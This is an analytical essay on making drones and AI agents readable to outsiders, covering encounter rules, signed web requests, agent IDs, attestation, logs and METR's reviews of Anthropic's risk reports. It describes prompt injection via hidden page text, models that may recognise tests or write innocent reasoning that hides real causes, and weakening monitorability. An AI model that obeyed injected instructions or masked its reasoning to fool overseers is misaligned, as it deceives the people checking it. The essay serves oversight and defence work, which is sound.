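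Declared operating areas are easier to check, because radar shows where a machine is. Suppose a government announces that its survey drones will work in a certain area for three days, and that 5% of its survey flights but 60% of its spying flights leave the area. Seeing a drone outside the area then multiplies the odds that it is spying by 12. If the government instead declares the whole sea for the whole year, all its drones stay inside and observers learn nothing from the declaration. States can also use a declared area to claim control, as Russia did with its no-fly zone. Shugart doubts that the United States and China would agree on permanent areas closed to armed drones, but suggests that either country could announce temporary ones when tensions rise.

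A standard response to a hail could be a message, a maneuver or both. A message is easy to program, so an attacker would send it too. A maneuver is more informative if it interrupts an attack. The border drone from earlier had a 14% chance of being an attack, 66% an errand and 19% a malfunction. Suppose the rule requires it to turn away from whoever hails it, and 95% of drones on errands would do so, but only 20% of attackers and 10% of broken drones. A turn then lowers the probability of an attack to about 4%. If the drone flies straight on, the probability of an attack rises to 35%, but malfunction becomes the most likely explanation at 54%.

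A coast guard, for example, could abuse this rule by hailing a rival's drone repeatedly to push it out of a disputed strait. CNAS also notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed system to study its reaction, which it calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". The two sides could limit both abuses by requiring a drone to turn away only within a certain distance, and only once per encounter.

Incident hotlines let the observer ask the sender what a machine is doing and compare the answer with the machine's track. A hostile sender could use the line to stall by reporting a malfunction and asking for ten more minutes. Shugart proposes a signal for a machine that has "gone rogue", meaning that its operators have lost effective control. The signal would be more believable if the sender also gave permission to shoot the machine down, because an attacker would be giving up its own weapon. But a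 hostile sender using a cheap decoy would lose little by giving permission, and would still have an excuse for entering the other country's airspace.

An agreement could limit when a machine may shoot without a person's approval. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only if somebody fires on them first. If every country adopted it and every system worked, no autonomous system would fire first. An observer who saw one do so could infer that a person had ordered the shot, that the machine had malfunctioned, or that the country's promise was false. But no observer can check the promise before that shot, and CNAS lists such rules of engagement as unverifiable.

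A rival could also exploit the limit by doing everything short of firing, such as dumping fuel. Mistakes would still occur. Suppose each boat has a 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter of mistaking something harmless for incoming fire. If pairs of such boats meet 5,000 times a year, they will exchange fire by mistake once a year on average. A fleet with that many encounters needs either a much lower error rate or a rule that boats withdraw before returning fire.

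### When a crisis is already under way

CNAS tested its proposed measures in a tabletop exercise about a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China. It concluded that the measures may be of limited use in a full crisis, because one or both sides might set them aside. Uncrewed craft could then be attractive as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, since a government could send or destroy a drone to apply pressure without killing anyone. Rules that discouraged this might leave it with only more dangerous options. Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which players responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone, give this reasoning some support.

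The exercise started with a crisis, so it is better evidence about what officials might do in one than about how often crises would begin. The measures could still prevent crises by reducing everyday accidents, which the exercise couldn't test. The Mediterranean in 1973 is a partial counterexample, since rules of conduct seem to have held at a tense moment. But neither superpower was then using harassment of the other's ships as its main way to apply pressure, and CNAS expects drones to be used for that purpose.

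Agreements can also preserve some restraint even when they fail to prevent conflict. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border. The agreements did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onward, but CNAS thinks they may have kept the death toll down, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. Relations kept deteriorating afterward, and some Indians believe both sides now regularly violate the agreements.

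The right to suspend the rules could help observers, because a government that announces an exemption for its drones warns its rival to stop relying on the usual signals. But a government planning a surprise would break the rules without an announcement, so observers couldn't take the lack of one as reassurance.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have recently made several commitments about military AI, but most concern how a state controls its own weapons, which outsiders can't see.

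The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, but it isn't legally binding. Among other things, it calls on states to test their systems and to be able to shut down ones that behave in unintended ways. Breaking Defense reported that representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington in 2024 to work out how to apply it. If states do test more thoroughly, malfunctions should become rarer and a machine's behavior should become somewhat better evidence of its sender's intent, although the declaration doesn't give observers a way to determine the intent behind any particular machine's behavior.

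In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice. Even if both keep the promise, a patrol drone that comes too close to a ship is unlikely to be carrying out a major decision. The same month, China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in a joint statement that doesn't mention AI, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

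A summit in Washington in September 2026 produced more practical steps. China and the US agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their officers met in Shanghai and reviewed how both countries had applied the 2014 encounter rules that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). This annual meeting resembles the reviews that settled complaints in the 1980s and would be a natural place to start covering uncrewed craft.

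In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether the rules will be binding. The negotiators have a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) by the convention's group of government experts (GGE on LAWS), which describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. An observer can't tell by looking at a passing drone whether it fits this description.

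| Measure | What it governs | Does it help an observer read a particular machine? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China encounter rules of 2014 | Conduct of military ships and aircraft that meet | Yes for crewed craft, doubtful for uncrewed ones |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Communication about incidents | Yes, if someone answers quickly and truthfully |
| Political Declaration | How states develop and use military AI | No, though it may make accidents rarer |
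| Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump–Xi agreement | Major military decisions involving AI | No |
| Geneva talks | Autonomous weapons | Only if the rules cover visible conduct, such as where and when the weapons operate |

### Verification, ambiguity and secrecy

CNAS accepts that outsiders cannot verify whether a system is autonomous, and would base agreements on what they can check, such as a machine's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons. A rule that all uncrewed craft must stay 2 kilometres from crewed ships works the same way whether a person or software is steering. RAND's proposal to judge satellites by their behavior follows the same logic. For rules about distance and maneuver, this is a convincing answer to the objection that agreements about autonomous systems are pointless if outsiders cannot verify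 autonomy. It does not work for a promise to shoot second or a ban on nuclear weapons aboard drones, because observers cannot check compliance with either until it is too late.

A second difficulty is that some states benefit from ambiguity. Shugart writes that Chinese officials try to discourage American operations near China by deliberately raising the perception of risk, and clear rules would undercut that. A state can also sign an agreement and continue its harassment with ships and aircraft that the agreement doesn't cover. Pedrozo opposed an American agreement with China partly because civilian agencies' ships and aircraft carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009, and an agreement between navies wouldn't have covered them. In 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing.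 Drones offer the same loophole because private companies can operate them under contract, and CNAS mentions companies that run uncrewed boats for the U.S. Navy.

An agreement that covered every craft a government owns, hires or directs would narrow the loophole, though observers would still have to prove who gave the orders. An agreement can also be useful even if the worst offender ignores it. Suppose a navy records 40 dangerously close drone approaches a year, of which 4 are deliberate harassment and 36 result from carelessness or faults. If the honest senders adopt common rules and their 36 fall to 6, the share of deliberate approaches rises from 10% to 40%, and the offender can less easily pass off harassment as an accident. Observers should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from a refusal to sign. American officials, for example, repeatedly rejected an incidents agreement with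 China, and in 2011 Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the U.S. Navy, said that the existing international rules were adequate.

Militaries also worry that disclosure reveals weaknesses. If a military publishes its frequencies and minimum distances, a rival learns what to jam and how close it can come without a reaction. Horowitz and Scharre raise a related concern that sharing methods for testing AI could help an adversary build more effective weapons. They leave open whether a reliable enemy weapon is worse than one prone to accidents.

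A military can avoid much of what it would lose by publishing how its drones behave. A drone can answer hails on one frequency and take its orders on another, so jamming the first doesn't disable it. The published distance at which the drone will defend itself can be larger than the real one, which keeps the real distance secret and leaves a margin for error. A rival can learn much of the rest by provoking the drone and watching how it responds, which is riskier for both sides than reading a document. Publishing does give up the advantage of surprise, so a state that plans to use its drones for surprise has good reason to refuse.

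## Making AI agents readable to outside parties

The encounter rules proposed for drones depend on what outsiders can see, such as a boat's position and lights. An AI agent visiting a website shows only its requests. To learn more, the site's operator needs information from the sender or from someone who can vouch for the agent. The table begins with the least revealing information.

| Information | Who can vouch for it | How it can mislead |
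|---|---|---|
| Who sent the agent | Whoever controls the web address that publishes its key | A stolen key, or a new address with no history |
| Which model it runs | The maker of the chip it runs on | A key extracted from the chip, or a second model elsewhere |
| Its task | The sender or the AI provider | A respectable task that hides the real one |
| Its permissions | The service that granted them | Permissions broader than the task needs |
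| Its actions | Whoever keeps the log, and the sites it visited | Missing entries |
| Its reasons | The provider, for the text but not for its truth | Reasoning that leaves out the real cause |

### A signed request, step by step

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent can sign its requests cryptographically, such as when a freight company's agent requests the berth timetable from a foreign port's website. The draft is part of Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

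The company first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, at a fixed address on its own website. The visit then goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a request for the timetable and adds the web address where the company publishes its key.
2. It signs a short list of items with the private key, including the port's web address, the time and an expiry time.
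3. The port's website fetches the public key from the company's address over an encrypted connection.
4. It checks that the signature matches the key and has not expired.
5. It decides whether to answer, and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.

| Stage | What the port has learned | What it has not learned |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | The sender claims a certain web address | Whether the claim is true |
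| The port has the public key | That address publishes this key | Whether the key's holder signed this request |
| The signature matches | A holder of the key signed a message to the port | Whether this is a copy of an earlier message, who runs the agent, and what its client wants |
| The same address signs again | The port is dealing with the same address as before | Whether the client or the purpose has changed |

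Even the guarantee in the third row is weaker than it seems. In the simplest version, the signature covers the port's name but not the page or the content of the request, so anyone who copied the message could reuse its signature to open a different page or submit a form. The signature in the draft's example is valid for just over three hours, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. An agent can prevent most of this reuse by also signing the exact page address, the type of request and a digest of any content it sends.

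Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. The company can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh their copies. In the draft's example, that could take a day.

### What a recognized address is worth

The main benefit of signing is that a site can keep a record of how a sender behaves. If a company's agents have made 10,000 signed visits without abuse, and the visits are independent and typical of future ones, the true rate of abuse is probably below 0.03%. Without signatures, the site can't tell which visits came from the company's agents.

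The protocol doesn't try to stop a hostile sender from abandoning its address after an attack and setting up another. But a new address has no record, and building one takes time. An address with years of good conduct therefore works like the deposit in the discussion of costly signals, because the sender would lose its value by attacking. As with the deposit, that may not deter a sender who would gain more from a single attack than the address is worth.

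Meunier and Major argue that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, which is nearly right while few agents sign. Suppose hostile agents never sign. If 5% of honest agents sign, an unsigned request multiplies the odds that its sender is hostile by only 1.05, but if 95% sign, the factor is 20. An honest sender who refuses to sign because they value anonymity would then look suspicious.

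Adoption of signed requests is still partial. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* lists Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS and Akamai among the platforms that support the signing protocol, and OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus among the companies that sign their agents' requests. CHEQ reports that Shopify announced in May 2026 that it was signing, and that Google began using signatures to identify its crawlers in June. Fingerprint and CHEQ both sell bot-detection tools, so they have an interest in presenting the technique as a success. Meunier and Major's text is still a working draft, and they write that most web requests carry no signature.

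### Identifying one agent among many

Web Bot Auth identifies a service, so if an AI provider signs for all its customers' agents with one address, a port can't tell a shipping clerk's agent from a smuggler's. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance, which is roughly one user's session with a model, much as a tail number identifies a particular airplane and not just its type. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because they have different instructions, or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

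The proposed ID combines a unique identifier with attributes such as the company running the agent, the model's test results and any earlier incidents. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs can link back to it, so investigators who catch one agent in an influence campaign could find the others. An earlier proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), calls the attached information an "agent card" and also allows a much weaker identifier, which shows only that some agent took part.

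Chan and colleagues describe three ways to fake an ID. An attacker can alter it on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a trusted author, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections deal with the first attack and digital signatures with the second. Preventing the third requires a cryptographic link between the ID and what the agent sends. Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever wrote the ID. A hostile government could issue cryptographically valid IDs that falsely list its spying agents as belonging to a university.

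Identification can also help after something has gone wrong. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests linking an identifier that works anywhere on the internet to a local one inside the provider's own systems, where the provider can confirm that the agent exists. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and co-authors, compares agent IDs to the process numbers that let an operating system monitor or restrict a single program. An ID could let a provider stop one harmful agent without shutting down everyone else's. The paper also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

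Some agents will carry no ID. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing them to their owners through the company that supplies the model. An investigator plants a marker, called a canary, in content the agent will read, and the supplier searches its records for the session containing it. A distinctive string of text works almost perfectly if nobody is trying to evade it. If the owner is, the investigator instead builds the marker into the meaning of the content, so that it survives paraphrasing and filtering it out makes the agent worse at its task. This method identifies an owner only after somebody starts an investigation, so ordinary users don't have to identify themselves everywhere. It can't trace an agent whose owner runs an open model on private computers.

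### Which model is running

Attestation provides cryptographic evidence that a particular program or model is running. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. A special chip computes the hash of the software, including the model's weights, as it loads. The observer then sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs both the hash and the number using a key that its manufacturer installed, and the observer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of a known model. The random number prevents the sender from replaying an old report.

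Attestation shows the observer that a file is loaded on a genuine chip, but the observer can't tell from the file's hash what the model will do unless someone has tested a model with the same hash. Even then, the prompt may differ from the one used in testing. The agent may also send its hard decisions to a second model on another computer. To link a message to the attested model, the attested software must create its own signing key and keep it inside the protected part of the chip.

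Attestation moves the observer's trust from the sender to the chip's manufacturer. Chinese and American observers may be unwilling to rely on signatures from each other's companies. The sender also has the chip and could try to extract its secret keys, as researchers have done with several kinds of protected chip. A government with a well-equipped laboratory is a much more capable attacker than the criminals that commercial products mainly have to withstand.

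Even so, attestation could strengthen software restraints that a sender can otherwise delete unnoticed. Suppose a government agrees that its drones will attest every hour that their geofence is installed. Deleting the geofence would change the hash, and a missed report would also be a warning. But under heavy jamming, drones with the geofence intact would miss reports too, and an attacker that needs only 40 minutes could delete the geofence just after one report and finish before the next.

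### Tasks, permissions and logs

Meunier and Major mention that an agent could add a line to its request "expressing its intent" and include that line in the signature. The signature prevents others from changing the statement and makes it hard for the company running the agent to deny it later. It doesn't show that the statement is true, since an agent spying on a port can sign "checking berth availability" as easily as one arranging freight. The port therefore has little reason to trust the statement unless it can punish the company for lying.

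A permission is more useful because the port can enforce it. The port's server could issue a signed token that lets the agent read the timetable until midnight and do nothing else. The agent presents the token with each request, and the server refuses any request the token doesn't allow. An agent with such a token can't cancel a rival's booking, whatever its client wants. The port only has to decide whether to let the client read the timetable, which may still be a serious question if a navy's supply ships use the port. Web Bot Auth doesn't define permissions, so a site would have to combine it with another system.

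An agent's operator can keep a tamper-evident log to show afterward what the agent did. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, and correcting entry 51 causes the same mismatch with entry 52. The operator could still rewrite everything from entry 50 onward, so it regularly gives the latest hash to outsiders. Anyone who holds that hash can later detect a change to the entries before it, without having seen their contents.

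The method protects entries once they exist, but the operator can leave an action out or record a false one. The port's own log can help reveal such errors. If it shows 12 requests from the agent and the operator's log shows 11, one of the logs is wrong. For actions that touch no outside system, there may be no second record to compare. An intact log also helps only if someone searches it, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins left out some transcripts.

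### Why identity is not intent

An agent can do harm even when it identifies itself honestly and nobody has stolen its key. Suppose the freight company's agent reads a tide table on another website, and the page contains hidden instructions to download the port's staff directory. If the agent follows them, the company's system signs the request as usual. The port correctly identifies the company, but the instructions came from whoever wrote the hidden text. This kind of hijacking is called prompt injection.

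An agent could also request the directory because it misunderstood its task and thought it needed to phone the harbor master, or because its client is a smuggler who wants to know which customs officers work at night. The signature is equally valid in all these cases, so its likelihood ratio between them is 1 and it doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

A signature can move the agent into a group with a different base rate of hostile clients. Suppose 5% of agents from unknown senders have hostile clients. A provider that checks its customers carefully might reduce that to 1%, while one that accepts anyone leaves it at 5%. Only the careful provider's signature should reassure the port, even though both signatures are equally secure. The port would need to know how the provider screens its clients, which the protocol doesn't cover.

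After an incident, a log that contains the hidden text is good evidence that the agent was hijacked. It doesn't fully clear the company, because a hostile company could plant the text on a page it secretly controls and send its own agent to read it. This excuse becomes easier to believe as real hijackings become more common, just as frequent jamming makes it easier to believe that a drone strayed by accident. An honest company can make its agent less likely to be misread by having it ask for the timetable first, much as a robot can exaggerate its path to show where it is going.

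### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the freight agent wrote "I need the harbor master's number to confirm the booking" just before opening the staff directory, that would suggest a misunderstanding rather than espionage. Drones and satellites provide no comparable record. The text can also show which page or instruction the agent was responding to, and investigators can check that against the log.

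What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of its intentions than an explanation it gives afterward, because nobody has yet asked it to justify itself. But an agent can reach a decision for reasons that don't appear in its text, and a hostile operator can instruct it to write innocent ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that several properties that oversight of AI agents relies on are weakening, and written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence.

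Jervis's problem of manipulated indices applies here too. Senders who know that observers treat innocent reasoning as proof of good intent have a motive to train models to produce it, so such reasoning would gradually lose its value as evidence. Suspicious reasoning would remain strong evidence, since few senders would want to fake it.

A tamper-evident log could show that the company running a model hasn't edited the model's stated reasons since an incident, but not that those were its real reasons.

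### Programs that can read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, showed that two programs could, in theory, do much better if each could read the other's source code. Suppose two patrol boats meet once, and each can hold back or attack. The numbers are each side's gains, with boat A's first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
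| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. Now suppose each side submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing, and both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack." The texts match, so both boats hold back and each side gets 3. If one side switches to any other program, the texts differ and its rival attacks, so the side that switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs from which neither side can gain by switching a program equilibrium.

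This program is fragile, because an extra space in one copy would start a fight. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that holds back unconditionally a small fraction of the time, say one time in twenty. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another inside it, until one holds back without simulating further, after an average of 20 levels. Every program above it then copies this choice, so both boats hold back. The two programs no longer need identical text, and a program that always attacks could exploit this one only one time in twenty.

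These results assume that each program sees the code that will really run, can work out what that code will do, and knows that nothing outside the code will change the decision. Attestation might satisfy the first assumption. Large learned models fail the second, because their behavior depends on an enormous number of weights that nobody can read like a list of rules. They also fail the third, because prompts, search results and tools affect what they do, and a commander may be able to overrule them.

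A rival with a copy of the model could run it in simulated encounters. If the model never attacked first in 1,000 encounters, the true rate of first attacks in similar encounters would probably be below 0.3%. But the model might behave differently if it detected the test, or a real encounter might differ from all the simulated ones. The rival could also use its copy to search for situations in which the model fails to defend itself, so a party that shared its model's weights could end up worse off than if the rival had misread the model.

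A more practical use of the idea is to put the learned model behind a small program with fixed rules. The model could propose any action, but the program would block the boat from firing unless two separate sensors had detected incoming fire. Engineers on both sides could read a program this small, and attestation could show that it was installed. Observers could then partly verify a promise not to fire first. They would still have to trust the sensors and would need to know that the model had no other way to fire the gun.

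### What an outside assessor can establish

A sender that won't show its system to a rival may show it to a third party, which then publishes its conclusions. The evaluation group METR has done this for Anthropic, whose competitors and critics are in a position somewhat like that of a rival state. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have severe misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) that nobody has noticed. It admits that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognize tests more often, than it believes.

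In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

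Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether the argument supported its conclusion but not whether the report was accurate or complete. They could also give outsiders a less flattering view than Anthropic's own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reassurance rested on the model's limited abilities, so it doesn't carry over to a more capable model.

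Assessors have since had more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

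The deeper access made the findings harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted material. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about it, so even complete access to a system's records may not be enough to establish what they mean.

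An assessor's independence matters as much as its access. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed the social ties, and also that it shares a building with some AI company staff. This doesn't show that its conclusions are wrong, and the October review was unflattering. But a rival would reasonably demand a more independent assessor.

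Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a sender is hostile, and an assessor approves 95% of harmless senders and 40% of hostile ones. An approval lowers the probability of hostility to about 10%. If hostile senders can pressure the assessor into approving 80% of them, an approval lowers it only to about 17%. Governments appoint supervisors for banks, but rival states have no common government to appoint an assessor, so they would probably need a joint team or one from a country both trust.

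METR's reviews of these risks also focused more on the models than on the intentions of Anthropic or its customers. A favorable safety assessment can make a later incident look more hostile. Suppose one kind of agent harms a site through malfunction in 1 visit in 1,000 and on a client's orders in 1 visit in 10,000. A harmful visit is then ten times more likely to be a malfunction than deliberate. If an assessor shows that malfunctions occur in only 1 visit in 100,000, a harmful visit is instead ten times more likely to be deliberate.

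### Disclosure, privacy and military secrecy

An agent's log may contain a client's contracts or medical records, and its prompt may reveal a company's plans. Chan and colleagues suggest disclosing different parts of an agent's ID to different parties. For example, a port might learn only that a licensed company had sent the agent, while a court could obtain the client's name. They warn that anyone who receives a name can pass it on. They also recommend using IDs mainly where agents can do a lot of harm, such as in financial transactions. Unidentified agents could still use services, perhaps with tighter limits. Meunier and Major also advise against giving individuals their own signing keys, because sites could use the keys to track them.

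Militaries risk more by making their systems readable. A drone that broadcasts a signed identity also reveals its position, and an enemy could learn from a published prompt what the drone will ignore. Identifying a drone on a routine patrol near a neighbor's coast may do the sender little harm and even be useful. But a sender will refuse to identify a drone on a secret reconnaissance flight, so a refusal is only weak evidence of an attack.

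Governments could protect some secrets by disclosing them only after an incident. Before takeoff, a government would compute the hash of a drone's mission file together with a long random number, and give the hash to a neutral country. The hash reveals nothing about the route, and the random number stops a rival from hashing likely routes to find a match. If the drone strays, the government can publish the file and the number. Anyone can then confirm that the file existed before the flight and see whether the planned route crossed the border.

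A government that planned an incursion could deposit several hashes and later reveal the file with the most innocent route, so the neutral country should accept only one hash for each numbered drone. The government could also deposit the hash of one file and load a different file onto the drone. Investigators could compare the two files if they recovered the drone's memory, but that might be impossible if the drone exploded or sank.
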